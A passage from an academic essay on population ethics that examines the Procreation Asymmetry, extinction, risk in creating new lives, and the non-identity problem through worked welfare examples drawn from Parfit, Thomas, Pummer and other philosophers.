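The miserable person in Mixed would rather we had chosen Empty, but the people who exist in Mixed have 84,870 points there and only 5,000 in Empty, so the second condition fails and the miserable person can't reasonably object. Nobody can reasonably object to Empty either, since nobody who exists there would be better off in Mixed, so we may choose either Mixed or Empty. But the sufferers in Miserable can reasonably object, because Empty meets all four conditions.

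Campbell shows that the theory goes wrong when we add a third option.

| Option | Ella | Fred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | doesn't exist |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −10 | 1,000 |

Ella should be able to object to Option 1, since everyone would have a good life in Option 2. But Fred can reasonably object to Option 2, because he would have 1,000 points in Option 3. Ella can't reasonably object to Option 3, because Fred's happiness makes its total so large. Option 2 therefore fails the fourth condition, so Ella has no reasonable objection to Option 1. The theory then permits us to leave her miserable even though this benefits nobody.

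According to Campbell, the problem extends beyond Horton. Many theories explain the Asymmetry by saying that an act is permissible if it results in no harm, at least when only welfare is at stake. Campbell proves that each of these theories has at least one of four bad implications: a troubling duty to avoid creating people whose good lives could have been better, a permission like the one to leave Ella miserable, a permission to allow unlimited harm, or a situation in which every option is wrong.

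### Whether extinction is bad in itself

Roberts distinguishes the question of whether extinction would be worse than survival from the question of whether we may choose survival when some people will be miserable. These arguments treat them as one question. Antinatalists think extinction would be better than survival, while McMahan thinks it would be the worst practically possible outcome. Roberts holds that it would be neither better nor worse if other things are equal, meaning that existing people are equally well off either way, all the new people are happy, and no available future would be better still for the new people. The last condition deals with the earlier example in which we could add someone at 5 or at 6. If the new person could have been at 6, Roberts counts adding them at 5 as worse than both adding them at 6 and adding no one.

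Other things usually aren't equal, because a disaster that killed everyone would inflict huge losses on existing people, and Roberts counts those losses in full. But she worries that if extinction were as bad as McMahan believes, it could be right to make existing people much worse off to prevent it.

McMahan argues from Jonathan Glover's case of a pill that makes everyone alive as well off as possible but leaves them infertile. In Roberts's version, existing people have a welfare level of 10 if they take the pill. If they don't, they have a level of 8, and many future people also exist at 10. If taking the pill makes things worse, it must be because of the people who never exist. Roberts agrees that these people matter, but holds that what they lose by never existing doesn't count against a future in which they never exist. She also finds the case hard to imagine, because we have to suppose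 that people aren't terribly bothered by being the last generation.

Knutsson makes a related point about a group of people who could decide not to have children, in which case a language and a natural area would be lost. If it seems better for them to have children, that is weak evidence against the Asymmetry, because we may be thinking about the language or the natural area. His point applies to most stories about extinction, so we have reason to put more trust in cases like Mixed that leave out such details.

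On the second question, Roberts discusses McMahan's example of a distant planet. We can populate it with a huge number of people whose lifetime welfare will be 10, but it is statistically certain that a smaller number will be at −10. McMahan thinks the Asymmetry would require us to leave the planet empty. Roberts replies that populating it is permissible because doing so offers each possible person a high chance of a very good life and a low chance of a miserable one. She compares this to gambling on behalf of your own child, who will have a lifetime welfare of zero if you do nothing. It can be permissible to do something that will very probably give the child a much better life, even though it might leave the child miserable.

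Roberts nevertheless thinks that the populated planet is a worse outcome than the empty one. The losses of its miserable people count against it, whereas the happy people's loss from never existing doesn't count against the empty planet. So her view ranks Mixed below Empty but may still permit us to choose Mixed. It is uncomfortable to permit an act that is certain to have a worse outcome. The permission also depends on our not knowing who will be miserable. If we knew which of the 1,000 people in Mixed would be at −50, that person wouldn't have a high chance of a good life, and Roberts's argument couldn't justify creating them.

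### Suffering that happiness can't outweigh

Mogensen, Pummer and Roberts all allow happiness, or a good chance of it, to excuse some misery. Others believe that no amount of happiness could outweigh the worst suffering. Roger Crisp defends this view in *Pessimism about the Future*, though he claims only that it is no less reasonable than the alternatives. He imagines an asteroid that would immediately destroy all sentient life on Earth and prevent it from evolving again, and he defines a pessimist as someone who thinks the collision would be good overall.

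Crisp imagines an hour of severe torture by electric shock, which involves terror, humiliation and despair as well as pain. He finds it as reasonable to say that no amount of pleasure could outweigh this hour as to say that some amount could. Adding knowledge, friendship and great art might not be enough either. If he is right, there is a discontinuity between this kind of suffering and lesser pains, which enough happiness can outweigh.

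This is a problem for Mogensen's reply to Holtug, which requires that large gains for some people can outweigh another person's misery. It doesn't rely on the Asymmetry, since a pessimist can agree that happy lives make the world better and still think that nothing makes up for the torture. The pessimist will condemn any future that contains such an hour when the alternative doesn't, even if the victim already exists. Whether this applies to Mixed depends on what the life at −50 is like, because a life can be miserable without involving agony.

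The best-known objection uses a spectrum of pains that starts with an hour of pain from a hangnail and gets very slightly worse at each step until it reaches an hour of torture. Some finite amount of happiness outweighs the first hour, but supposedly no amount outweighs the last. So there seems to be a step where a slight worsening, perhaps a slightly higher voltage in one electric shock, turns pain that happiness can outweigh into pain that it can't. It is hard to believe that so small a change could matter so much.

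Crisp replies that the pain becomes agonising at some stage, and that we don't need to know exactly where. We can tell that a man with no hair is bald without knowing how many hairs make the difference. The comparison shows that we can be confident about the two ends of the spectrum. But it matters little whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald, whereas a pessimist must say that a blurry boundary separates suffering we could accept for a good enough future from suffering we couldn't accept for any future.

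A second objection is that the hour of torture could be divided into 3,600 separate seconds and scattered across an enormously long and happy life. It would seem foolish to choose immediate death over that life because of an occasional awful second. Crisp replies that the pessimist can say we are focusing on how bad each second is and failing to grasp the sum. Crisp's other reply is that much of what makes torture so bad is dreading the next few minutes, and we can only understand how bad that is by imagining a continuous stretch. This reply is more convincing, but accepting it means conceding that the scattered seconds may not be as bad as the hour.

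Crisp also points out that most people who make these judgements have never been tortured, and that even people who have been in agony may be unable to remember how bad it was. This is a good reason to be less confident that happiness can outweigh torture. But it supports agnosticism at least as much as pessimism, since people in agony are also badly placed to appreciate the happiness they are comparing it with.

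Pessimism suggests that someone who could deflect the asteroid shouldn't. Crisp also considers whether it would support destroying life elsewhere, though he advocates neither course. Human extinction alone might not achieve what a pessimist wants. Negative utilitarianism holds that an outcome is worse if it contains more total suffering, and Smart objected that it would favour painlessly killing every human being. Mogensen points out that animals would go on suffering after humans were gone, so at most negative utilitarianism favours the extinction of every creature with welfare.

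### Taking a risk with a new life

One person in Mixed is certain to be miserable. When a couple have a child, the child usually isn't certain to be miserable, but might be. Pummer's case Expectably Happy Amy also involves only a risk of misery. Pressing a button creates Amy, who has a 99% chance of sixty years of happiness with no suffering and a 1% chance of six months of suffering with no happiness.

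Pressing the button has a 99% chance of creating a happy person and a 1% chance of creating a miserable one. Pummer says that the small risk of misery is a weak requiring reason not to create Amy, and that the large chance of happiness is a permitting reason strong enough to defeat it. A rival argument is that creating a happy person is permissible but not required, while creating a miserable one is wrong, so we have no duty to press the button and shouldn't take the risk. This argument would forbid all procreation, because every child has some chance of being miserable. It repeats Holtug's mistake with probabilities in place of people, since it counts the likely happiness as zero and then treats any risk of misery as decisive.

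*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) shows that this is surprisingly hard to build into a theory. Suppose we must minimise expected harm, and we can create Eve, whose welfare will be 100 if a coin lands heads or tails and −1 if it lands on its edge. Creating her involves a tiny expected harm and not creating her involves none, so we must not create her.

We could instead say that we harm people when we give them lower expected welfare than we could have, counting nonexistence as zero. But then failing to create someone who would certainly be happy is a large harm, and we are close to the total view. Thomas also considers comparing people's expected welfare on the assumption that they exist. In that case we should create Eve with welfare −10 for certain rather than take a tiny chance of creating her with welfare −11, because −10 is higher. This is clearly wrong, because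 if we took the chance, Eve would almost certainly never exist.

Thomas suggests that a plausible theory should imply something like this: if the new people would all have bad lives in expectation, we ought not to create them, and if they would all have good lives in expectation, we may create them but don't have to. If we count a year of happiness as 1 and a year of suffering as −1, Amy's expected welfare is

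(0.99 × 60) − (0.01 × 0.5) = 59.395,

so we may create her.

### From risky choices to certain ones

Thomas derives a full theory of risk from three principles about when to treat two choices alike. We treat the choice between A and B like the choice between C and D when we give matching verdicts, so C is required if A is, and D is required if B is.

Under Personwise Supervenience, we should treat the choice between A and B like the choice between C and D if the two choices are alike for each person considered separately. They are alike for a person if, for any x and y, the probability that the person gets x in A and y in B equals the probability that they get x in C and y in D. Here x and y can each be a welfare level or nonexistence.

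Statewise Supervenience concerns what people get in each possible state of the world, taken separately, such as a coin landing heads. Suppose that in each state, and for any x and y, as many people get x in A and y in B as get x in C and y in D. Then, again, we should treat the choice between A and B like the choice between C and D.

Scale Invariance allows us to replace each person with the same number of people who have exactly the same prospects.

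To apply the principles to Amy, suppose that we draw one of 100 lottery tickets and that she will be miserable only if we draw ticket 100.

1. By Scale Invariance, we can replace Amy with 100 people who have her prospects. They will all be miserable if we draw ticket 100, and otherwise they will all be happy.
2. By Personwise Supervenience, we can give each of them a different unlucky ticket, since each still has a 1% chance of misery. Now exactly one person will be miserable whichever ticket we draw.
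3. By Statewise Supervenience, we can make it the same person every time, since each ticket still leads to 99 happy people and one miserable one.

No uncertainty remains, so we should treat the choice to create Amy like the choice to create 99 people with sixty years of happiness each and one person with six months of suffering. Thomas proves that the principles reduce every risky choice to a riskless one in this way. Reversing the steps turns a riskless choice affecting many people into a risky choice affecting one. A theory of either kind of choice therefore determines what to do in every other choice. Under these principles, someone who maximises total welfare when there is no risk should maximise expected total welfare when there is.

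This is a challenge for anyone who thinks that happiness can justify suffering only in the same life. If they accept the principles and allow us to create Amy, they must also allow us to create the 99 happy people and the one miserable one. The principles also conflict with the idea that it matters whether we can identify the victim. By Statewise Supervenience, choosing Mixed when we know who will be at −50 is no different from choosing it when each of the 1,000 people has an equal chance of being that person. Roberts's argument about individual chances applies only to the second case.

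Someone who wants to keep these distinctions could reject Statewise Supervenience. Suppose we can give a benefit to one of two existing people. The principle treats tossing a coin to decide who gets it like giving it to one of them outright, even though many people think the coin toss is fairer. But the miserable person in Mixed will suffer just as much either way, so even if a lottery is fairer, it can't do much to justify the suffering.

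### Thomas on extinction

We still need a theory of riskless choices. In a talk on the paper, Thomas sketches one that requires us to improve future lives even when this changes who exists, but forbids us to create happy people at any cost to those who exist anyway. Suppose option A contains at least as many people as option B. Let N be the total welfare, in each option, of the people who exist in both. Let a be the average welfare of the people who exist only in A, let m and W be the number and total welfare of the people who exist only in B, and let e be the number of extra people in A. If we divide the welfare of the people who exist only in A in proportion to their numbers, the comparison is

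S = (N in A − N in B) + (m × a − W) + min(0, e × a).

We ought to choose A if S is positive and B if it is negative, and may choose either if S is zero. The last term counts the extra people only if their lives are bad on average. Mixed has 1,000 more people than Empty, with an average of 79.87, so S is zero and we may choose either. For Miserable, S is 100 − 50,000 = −49,900, so we must choose Empty.

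Under Thomas's theorem, we evaluate risky choices by using expected numbers and expected totals in the same formula. Suppose a future will contain either 1,000 new people at 80 or the same people at −50, with existing people unaffected. By this formula, we may choose that future over Empty as long as the chance of the bad result is below about 61.5%. This seems far too permissive, but we can avoid it without rejecting the theorem. If we give extra weight to miserable lives in the riskless theory, the principles extend that weight to risky choices.

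Thomas distinguishes two effects of extinction, the deaths of about eight billion existing people and the absence of everyone who would have come later. On the total view, the second could easily matter more, even if we can change the probability of extinction only slightly, as in Thornley's example of 10¹⁷ wonderful lives. On the Asymmetry, the absence of happy future people doesn't count against extinction, so the main reason to prevent it is that it would kill those who already exist. On the formula above, we aren't permitted to make existing people even slightly worse off just to create happy ones. Thomas recognises a softer version that would permit this, and thinks that if happy lives can justify creating some miserable ones, perhaps they can also justify making us somewhat worse off.

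The Asymmetry makes much less difference when the future people would be miserable. In one of Thomas's cases, Adam, who represents the present generation, can give up some welfare so that three people with good lives exist instead of three others with slightly bad ones. Adam can complain about his loss, but the three people with bad lives would have complaints too, and theirs could easily outweigh his. Thomas concludes that a great many views, including those on which the absence of happy future people is not bad, would support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives, even if they made people alive today somewhat worse off.

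## The non-identity problem in good, mediocre and miserable futures

In Thomas's case of Adam, some of the people we might create would have bad lives, so they could complain about being created. If their lives would instead be good, but much less good than those of the people who would otherwise have existed, it is hard to find anyone who could complain. This is the non-identity problem, and it arises for almost any choice that affects the distant future.

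### Why large policies change who exists

The best-known example is Parfit's depletion case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A community can either conserve certain natural resources or deplete them. If it depletes them, people will be slightly better off for the next two centuries, but after that the quality of life will be much lower, though lives will still be worth living. It seems obvious that the community should conserve, and the natural explanation is that depletion would be bad for the people who come later.

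But those people would never have existed under conservation. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm cell, and if our parents had conceived even a moment later, a different sperm cell would probably have reached the egg. A policy on resources changes where people work, when they travel and whom they meet, so it soon changes which children they conceive. Those children affect other people's lives and have children of their own. Parfit points out that these effects keep spreading, rather than dying away like ripples in a pool, until the two policies would lead to entirely different populations. Few of us could claim we would have been born if nobody had invented the railway or the car.

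The people living in the depleted world may wish that the community had conserved more, but then none of them would have been born. Their lives are worth living, so depletion wasn't worse for any of them, and the people who chose it gained from it. If an act can't be wrong unless it is worse for someone, depletion wasn't wrong.

One reply is that, before the community decides, any particular person has only a minute chance of being born two centuries later under either policy, so it isn't clear that depletion makes that person's existence more likely. Suppose the chance is one in a billion either way, and the person would have a welfare level of 80 under conservation and 5 under depletion. If we count nonexistence as zero, depletion lowers this person's expected welfare by 75 billionths of a point. That is far too little to explain why depletion is seriously wrong, unless we add up the losses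 of a vast number of possible people, nearly all of whom will never exist. Adding them up brings us close to the total view. The reply also doesn't help with our five futures, because we assumed that no new person could appear in more than one of them.

### Good against Mediocre

The choice between Good and Mediocre is a small version of the depletion case. The 100 existing people have a welfare level of 50 in Good and 51 in Mediocre. Good also adds 1,000 new people at 80, while Mediocre adds 1,000 different new people at 5.

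A narrow view permits creating a worse-off person instead of a different, better-off one when both lives would be good, whereas a wide view forbids it. The simplest narrow view compares only how the same people fare in each outcome. In Mediocre, the existing people each gain a point, and no new person is worse off than they could have been. So Mediocre is better on this view, even though its total welfare is 74,900 lower.

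Minimising total harm, which seemed the most promising view when we compared Empty with Miserable, leads to the same choice. The table shows the harm in two separate choices, measured as before by how far each person falls short of the best available outcome for them.

| Choice | Future | Harm to each existing person | Harm to each new person | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or Mediocre | Good | 1 | 0 | 100 |
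| Good or Mediocre | Mediocre | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Miserable or Worse Miserable | Miserable | 0 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Miserable or Worse Miserable | Worse Miserable | 0 | 90 | 90,000 |

If we must minimise total harm, we must choose Mediocre over Good. This would be true even if the new people in Good were at 8,000, or if those in Mediocre were at 0.1.

If we minimise harm, however, a small mistake about the neutral level can reverse the verdict. Suppose again that lives we scored at 10 are really neutral. The new people in Mediocre are then at −5, for a total of 5,000 points of harm, and we must choose Good. On the total view, Good ranks above Mediocre wherever zero lies.

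### Miserable against Worse Miserable

The existing people have a welfare level of 51 in both Miserable and Worse Miserable, and none of the victims in one future exists in the other. If we compare only how the same people fare, we have no basis for choosing between the two futures, even though the victims in Worse Miserable are 40 points worse off. If the existing people gained even one point from Worse Miserable, we would have to prefer it by that comparison.

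Parfit uses a similar case against views of this kind. In one outcome, Tom has fifty years of pain and Harry has one day of pain. In the other, Tom never exists, Dick has one day of pain and Harry has two. Only Harry exists in both outcomes, and he is better off in the first, so a same-person comparison favours the first. Parfit calls this absurd, because Harry's extra day of pain matters far less than Tom's fifty years.

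A person-affecting view can avoid this by measuring how far each miserable life falls below zero. The last two rows of the table do this, and the result favours Miserable by 40,000 points. This holds whether we say that never existing would have been better for the victims or, as Parfit does, only that their lives are bad for them. A victim in Worse Miserable can't claim that they would have been less miserable in Miserable, but their complaint about a life at −90 is more serious than any that someone in Miserable could make. If each existing person were one point better off in Worse Miserable, the harm in Miserable would rise only to 50,100.

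The non-identity problem therefore rules out person-affecting complaints about futures in which people have poor lives that are still worth living. Nobody in Mediocre has such a complaint, even if other people could have existed instead with far better lives, and even if the mediocrity would last for ever. The problem needn't rule out complaints about miserable futures, because the victims can complain about how bad their lives are without claiming that they could have been better off.

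### Accepting the narrow verdict

Some philosophers think we should accept that choosing a future like Mediocre isn't wrong. Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, describes the problem as five plausible premises that lead to an implausible conclusion, and thinks accepting the conclusion is more satisfactory than rejecting any premise. In his main case, which Woollard summarises, Wilma will have a blind child if she conceives now. If she first takes a tiny pill for two months, she will have a different child, who isn't blind. Boonin holds that Wilma does nothing wrong by conceiving now, though he concedes that this is implausible.

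Roberts (2019), in *Why Wear Blinders*, explains that Boonin's conclusion covers only choices without which the burdened person wouldn't have existed, and only if the choice harms nobody else. Boonin also restricts it to lives that aren't worse than no life at all. He agrees that Wilma makes the outcome worse, so he could say that Good is a better future than Mediocre but deny that we have to choose it. He compares Wilma's choice with declining to make a small gift that would save a distant child's life.

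Parfit replies that the comparison depends on how much of a sacrifice giving requires. Suppose the existing people would be at 50 in both Good and Mediocre. Choosing Good would then require no sacrifice from anyone and violate nobody's rights, and things would go much better. Parfit thinks it would clearly be wrong to choose Mediocre here, even though choosing it would be worse for no one. If he is right, the question isn't about how much morality can demand of us.

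Boonin also tries to explain why we have an intuition he considers mistaken. When people are badly off, somebody has usually made them worse off, and we find it hard to keep in mind that this isn't so in non-identity cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that philosophers have kept the distinction in mind since Parfit pointed it out, and still think depletion is wrong. Boonin's explanation is least convincing in a case where a society adopts a risky energy policy to make itself slightly better off, and five hundred years later the toxic waste leaks and kills tens of thousands of people who owe their existence to the policy. He calls the conclusion that adopting the policy isn't wrong even more implausible, but thinks every other solution is worse.

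Heyd's view is more radical. Because he thinks existence and nonexistence can't be compared, he denies that creating a child harms or wrongs that child, even if the child's life will be miserable. He calls such choices "genethical" and says they are neither wrong nor permissible. So if we have to choose between Miserable and Worse Miserable, on his view the victims' lives give us no moral reason to choose one over the other.

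Boonin's restriction to lives worth living is meant to avoid this, but it may be hard to defend. He thinks it is permissible to create the worse-off person because this harms no one. *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* argues that the same reasoning makes each option permissible in a choice that involves a person whose life would not be worth living. To resist this conclusion, someone who accepts the narrow verdict about Mediocre has to count misery as a harm in itself or claim that never existing would have been better for the victims.

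### Comparing what different people receive

Parfit's own solution is the Wide Principle, on which we compare the benefits that people receive in each outcome, whether or not they are the same people. In Mediocre, the new people get lives worth 5 each, whereas in Good, different people get lives worth 80 each. The new people in Good get 75,000 more points in total, and the existing people lose only 100. Parfit thinks similar claims apply to harms, so Miserable is better than Worse Miserable.

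Someone might give extra weight to the existing people's gains, as on soft comparativism. Parfit calls this a Two-Tier View. If each of their points counts k times as much, Mediocre is better than Good only if

100k > 75,000,

that is, if k is greater than 750. So even someone who gives a lot of extra weight to existing people should prefer Good.

Parfit rejects the Two-Tier View as a claim about outcomes, but thinks something like it could be true about what we ought to do. In one of his cases, either Jack lives to seventy and Jane to eighty, or Jack lives to seventy-one and Sally, who exists instead of Jane, lives to sixty. Parfit thinks things go better if Jane exists. But he finds it fairly plausible that, if Jack is seventy and about to die, we ought to give him the extra year. He also warns that if each generation favours itself in this way, the quality of life could get lower and lower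 until people have wrecked the Earth. The 100 people who choose Mediocre to gain one point each would set an example that their successors could follow.

Parfit also worried about how his argument would influence policy. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* (2020) quotes an earlier paper in which he asks whether we should ignore the point about identity when discussing social policies, and even pretend that depletion is against the interests of future people. The Wide Principle makes this pretence unnecessary, since it lets us say that depletion is less good for people without saying that it is worse for anyone.

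When the number of people differs, Parfit considers both the total benefit to everyone and the benefit to each person. He calls this the Wide Dual Principle. In the version of Mediocre with 16,000 new people at 5, those people receive 80,000 points in total, the same as the 1,000 new people in Good, but each receives only a sixteenth as much. The principle therefore favours Good, if we set aside the small loss to existing people. If Mediocre had 32,000 new people, the total benefit would favour Mediocre and the benefit to each person would favour Good. Parfit thinks the benefit to each matters more. He prefers one million people at 1,000 to one hundred billion at 1, although the larger population has a hundred times as much welfare. But he doesn't say how to weigh the two in general, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we can't test such principles until their defenders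 tell us.

The main difficulty for a person-affecting theorist is that the Wide Principle also implies that Good is in one way better than Empty, because it counts the happy lives in Good as benefits. Parfit welcomes this result, but someone who accepts the Asymmetry wants a reason to choose Good over Mediocre that isn't also a reason to choose Good over Empty.

### Roles, counterparts and standards

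Caspar Hare's approach relies on the fact that one description can fit different people. If a couple waits to have a child, "our child" will be better off, even though the phrase would have referred to someone else if they hadn't waited. Similarly, "the next generation" is better off in Good, at 80, than in Mediocre, at 5. In Empty there is no next generation, so nobody in that role is badly off, and we remain free not to create happy people.

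Parfit had noticed this way of talking and thought it hid the problem. In this sense, Wilma's conceiving now may be worse for her child, but it isn't worse for the particular child she has. Narveson made a similar point with the Fervians, who gained nothing from the Martians' happiness. Hare's idea is most plausible when someone has a duty to look after whoever fills a role. For example, parents are supposed to want a good life for their child before they know who the child will be. In the depletion case, Hare's idea would require us to have this kind of duty towards everyone who will live centuries from now, and it is less clear that we do.

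Meacham's theory uses counterparts instead of descriptions. We can pair each new person in Mediocre with a different new person in Good and treat each pair as one person for moral purposes. Each new person in Mediocre is then 75 points worse off than their counterpart. Mediocre contains 75,000 points of harm and Good still contains 100, so we must choose Good. If we pair up the victims in Miserable and Worse Miserable, everyone in Worse Miserable is 40 points worse off than their counterpart, so we must choose Miserable. The people in Good have no counterparts in Empty, so nobody in Empty misses out on a happy life.

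These results are attractive, but we need to know why the pairing matters. Suppose my welfare level is 5 and someone who would have existed instead of me would have been at 80. I haven't missed out on that person's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether my father's first child could have been me if he had never met my mother and had had a child with someone else. We can construct a theory on which the answer is yes, but it is hard to see what would justify it apart from the wish to solve the problem. *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare* argues that another attempt to find a middle way between narrow and wide views doesn't solve the broader problem behind the non-identity problem.

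Frick's theory also needs an extra principle to favor Good over Mediocre, because everyone in both futures has a good life and his conditional is true either way. As Pummer describes the principle Frick adds, we have a reason to create Bobby rather than Amy if creating Bobby would satisfy the standard for Bobby's life to a higher degree than creating Amy would satisfy the standard for hers, and the two standards are of the same kind. The principle only concerns which people to create, so it gives us no reason to prefer Good to Empty.

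Pummer doubts that the standards are of the same kind in the way the principle requires. If Amy has a good life, nobody can object that Bobby would have had a better one. Creating Amy might be worse for Amy and Bobby taken together, but the pair has no point of view of its own. The same objection applies to Hare and Meacham. All three proposals treat different people as interchangeable once it is settled that somebody will exist, which a defender of the narrow view thinks we can't do. Thornley argues that narrow and wide views both fail in further cases.

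### Harms and rights in lives worth living

Other philosophers look for a complaint that people with good lives could make about being created. Seana Shiffrin imagines that someone gives you a gold bar by dropping it from the sky, and it hits you on the head. You have been harmed, even though the gold more than makes up for it. Elizabeth Harman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups with Shiffrin's, holds that we harm a child if we cause the child to have pain, disease or an early death, even if the child couldn't have existed without them.

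Others appeal to rights. In a case of Kavka's, a couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and the couple wouldn't have conceived this child without the contract. Still, we might say they violate the child's right not to be born into slavery. One objection is that a person who is glad to be alive might waive this right. Another is that a couple who were slaves themselves, with no hope of escape, would violate the same right by having a child, but few people would blame them.

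Parfit has an argument against all such proposals. Any child Sarah conceives will have a disease that has no effects until it kills them at forty. Clare's child will have the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months, she will conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think that Sarah is permitted to have a child and that Clare ought to wait. But if Clare conceives now, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. So if Clare acts wrongly, the reason must involve the other child she could have had, rather than anything she does to her own child.

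### Suffering inside good lives

Pummer's theory, like Harman's, starts from the suffering in a good life, but whether the life's happiness can excuse the suffering depends on what else we could do. In his case Basic Non-Identity, you can create nobody, create Amy with sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering, or create Bobby with sixty years of happiness and no suffering.

1. Amy's suffering gives you a requiring reason not to create her. You have no other requiring reasons.
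2. If you compare creating Amy with creating nobody, her happiness is a permitting reason strong enough to make creating her permissible.
3. If you compare creating Amy with creating Bobby, her happiness gives you a permitting reason only insofar as it exceeds his, and it doesn't.

So it is wrong to create Amy, but you may create either Bobby or nobody. The Wide Principle couldn't imply this combination. Pummer leaves open whether you would wrong Amy by creating her, since she would have no complaint about her life as a whole.

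The Center for Reducing Suffering offers a simpler explanation of cases like this. If a woman can avoid having a child with a terrible disease by waiting, she should wait because this reduces suffering, no matter which child would suffer. That may be right, but by itself it doesn't explain why creating Amy would be permissible if Bobby weren't an option. Pummer uses permitting reasons to explain this.

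Suppose that each new person in Good has 80 points of happiness and no suffering, while each new person in Mediocre has 80 points of happiness and 75 of suffering. This case is like Basic Non-Identity, and the existing people's 100 points don't justify 75,000 points of suffering, so choosing Mediocre is wrong. Pummer thinks real climate policies often have this structure, because people in a damaged climate would probably suffer more.

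Matthew Hanser objected that Harman's reasoning gives the wrong answer about rescues. Suppose you can save either Dylan, who will have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering, or Ester, who will have sixty years of happiness and no suffering. Harman's reasoning seems to require you to save Ester, but many people think you may save either. Pummer replies that Dylan already exists and has a claim to be saved, which gives you a permitting reason to save him in particular. Nobody has a claim to be created. This fits the earlier case of Fiona and Georgina, where hardly anyone thought Georgina was entitled to an equal chance of existing.

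### Lives that differ only in happiness

Pummer's solution doesn't work if nobody would suffer. In Non-Suffering Non-Identity, you can create nobody, Amy with forty years of happiness, or Bobby with sixty. Amy would have nothing to complain about, so Pummer accepts the narrow verdict that you may create her. He thinks most people who disagree aren't imagining the case properly. Amy would have to appear as an adult on an uninhabited planet, never be even mildly bored, never have a frustrated desire and be perfectly content with a short life. *Couldn't Be Happier* (2025) also raises a worry about the intuition that we have a moral reason to create a person with a great life rather than a different person with a good one.

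We could avoid the narrow verdict by saying that people have a complaint if their happiness falls below some adequate level, such as 50. Each new person in Mediocre would then be at least 45 points short. Pummer rejects this because it would also forbid creating some contented people, like the Amy who lives for one pleasant day, when the alternative is to create nobody. He notes that some philosophers base the adequate level on what is normal. That seems especially unhelpful for judging whole futures, because a life at 5 is normal if everyone is at 5.

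Pummer's Equal Suffering Non-Identity case is more realistic. Amy would have forty years of happiness and Bobby sixty, and each would have six months of suffering. The requiring reasons against creating them are equally strong, so it seems you may create either. But here Pummer agrees with the common intuition that it is wrong to create Amy, and he adds the idea of silencing to explain why.

Silencing a requiring reason weakens or removes it, whereas a permitting reason only makes it permissible to act against the requiring reason. Pummer supports the idea of silencing with a case in which pressing a button would stop Fred from breaking his toe and also create Amy, who would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. He thinks you must press it. But six months of suffering is worse than a broken toe, so if the reason against creating Amy kept its full strength, pressing the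 button would be optional at most. Her happiness must therefore silence that reason. In Equal Suffering, Bobby's twenty extra years of happiness silence part of the reason against creating him rather than Amy. Amy has no extra happiness to silence the reason against creating her, so you have an overall requiring reason to create Bobby instead.

We can write this as a formula. Let a and b be the strengths of the reasons against creating Amy and Bobby, and let q be the share of Bobby's that his extra happiness silences. The overall requiring reason to create Bobby rather than Amy is

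R = a − (1 − q)b.

If we measure strength in months of suffering and q is a half, then R = 6 − 3 = 3. Longer lives usually contain more suffering as well as more happiness, so Pummer also considers a version in which Bobby has nine months of suffering. R is then positive only if q is more than a third, so that Bobby's extra happiness silences more than three months of his suffering. Pummer applies the same reasoning to vaccines that would lead to a future population that dies at sixty instead of a different population that dies at forty. If the extra happiness silences enough of the suffering, we have an overall requiring reason to invest in the vaccines.

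The formula also shows a weakness in the account. R can never exceed a, the strength of the reason based on Amy's suffering, however much happier Bobby would be. If Amy and Bobby would each suffer for only one minute, the reason to create Bobby is worth at most a minute of suffering, even though he would have twenty more happy years. If neither would suffer at all, there is no such reason. It is strange that Amy's missing years should matter only because she also suffers. Pummer says he isn't committed to this account of silencing, but any account that only weakens reasons based on suffering will have the same limit.

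The limit affects the choice between Good and Mediocre. Suppose the new people suffer equally in both futures, and the difference between 80 and 5 is entirely in happiness. If each new person has 3 points of suffering, the reason to choose Good could be worth up to 3,000 points, enough to outweigh the existing people's 100. If each has only 0.05 points, the reason is worth at most 50, so we may choose Mediocre. We may still choose Good, because its extra happiness gives us a permitting reason.

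The limit hardly matters when lives are miserable. In one of Pummer's cases, you must create either Amy, with sixty years of suffering and no happiness, or Bobby, with sixty years of suffering and fifty of happiness. Pummer needs silencing to explain why you must create Bobby, but Amy's suffering is so great that the reason to create him instead can be very strong. The limit also hardly matters in the choice between Miserable and Worse Miserable. If people in Worse Miserable are worse off because they suffer more, we have a stronger requiring reason against creating them even without silencing. If they are worse off only because they have less happiness, they still suffer enough for silencing to give us a strong reason to choose Miserable.

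## Whether the verdicts add up to a ranking

So far we have mostly compared the five futures in pairs, but choosing among many futures also requires the verdicts to form a consistent ranking. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X should be better than Z, and it would be odd if the order of X and Y changed because another future became possible. Person-affecting views often fail these conditions, but the failures come from cases where we might add people with good lives. When the only people we might add would be miserable, a person-affecting view can rank futures as consistently as the total view does.

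### Agreement with the total view about miserable futures

On one view, we should minimise total harm, counting nonexistence as zero welfare. Suppose that everyone whose existence depends on our choice would have zero or negative welfare in every future where they exist. People who exist whatever we choose can have any welfare level.

1. If a person's existence depends on our choice, there is an option in which they don't exist, which counts as zero for them. No option gives them more than zero, so zero is the best they can get.
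2. If this person exists in X at wᵢ(X), the harm to them is 0 − wᵢ(X). If they don't exist in X, they add nothing to its total harm or to its total welfare.
3. If a person exists whatever we choose, and the best level they can get is bᵢ, the harm to them in X is bᵢ − wᵢ(X).
4. Let B be the sum of bᵢ over everyone who exists whatever we choose. Adding up the harms in X gives

H(X) = B − V(X),

where H(X) is the total harm in X and V(X) is its total welfare. B is the same for every option, so the future with less harm is always the one with more welfare. Here is the calculation for a choice between Empty, Miserable and Worse Miserable.

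| Future | B | Total welfare | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5,100 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Miserable | 5,100 | −44,900 | 50,000 |
| Worse Miserable | 5,100 | −84,900 | 90,000 |

The two views also agree about how much worse one future is than another. Miserable has 49,900 more points of harm than Empty and 49,900 fewer points of welfare. New options that meet the condition can change B, but this adds the same amount to the harm in every future, so the order of the futures and the gaps between them stay the same.

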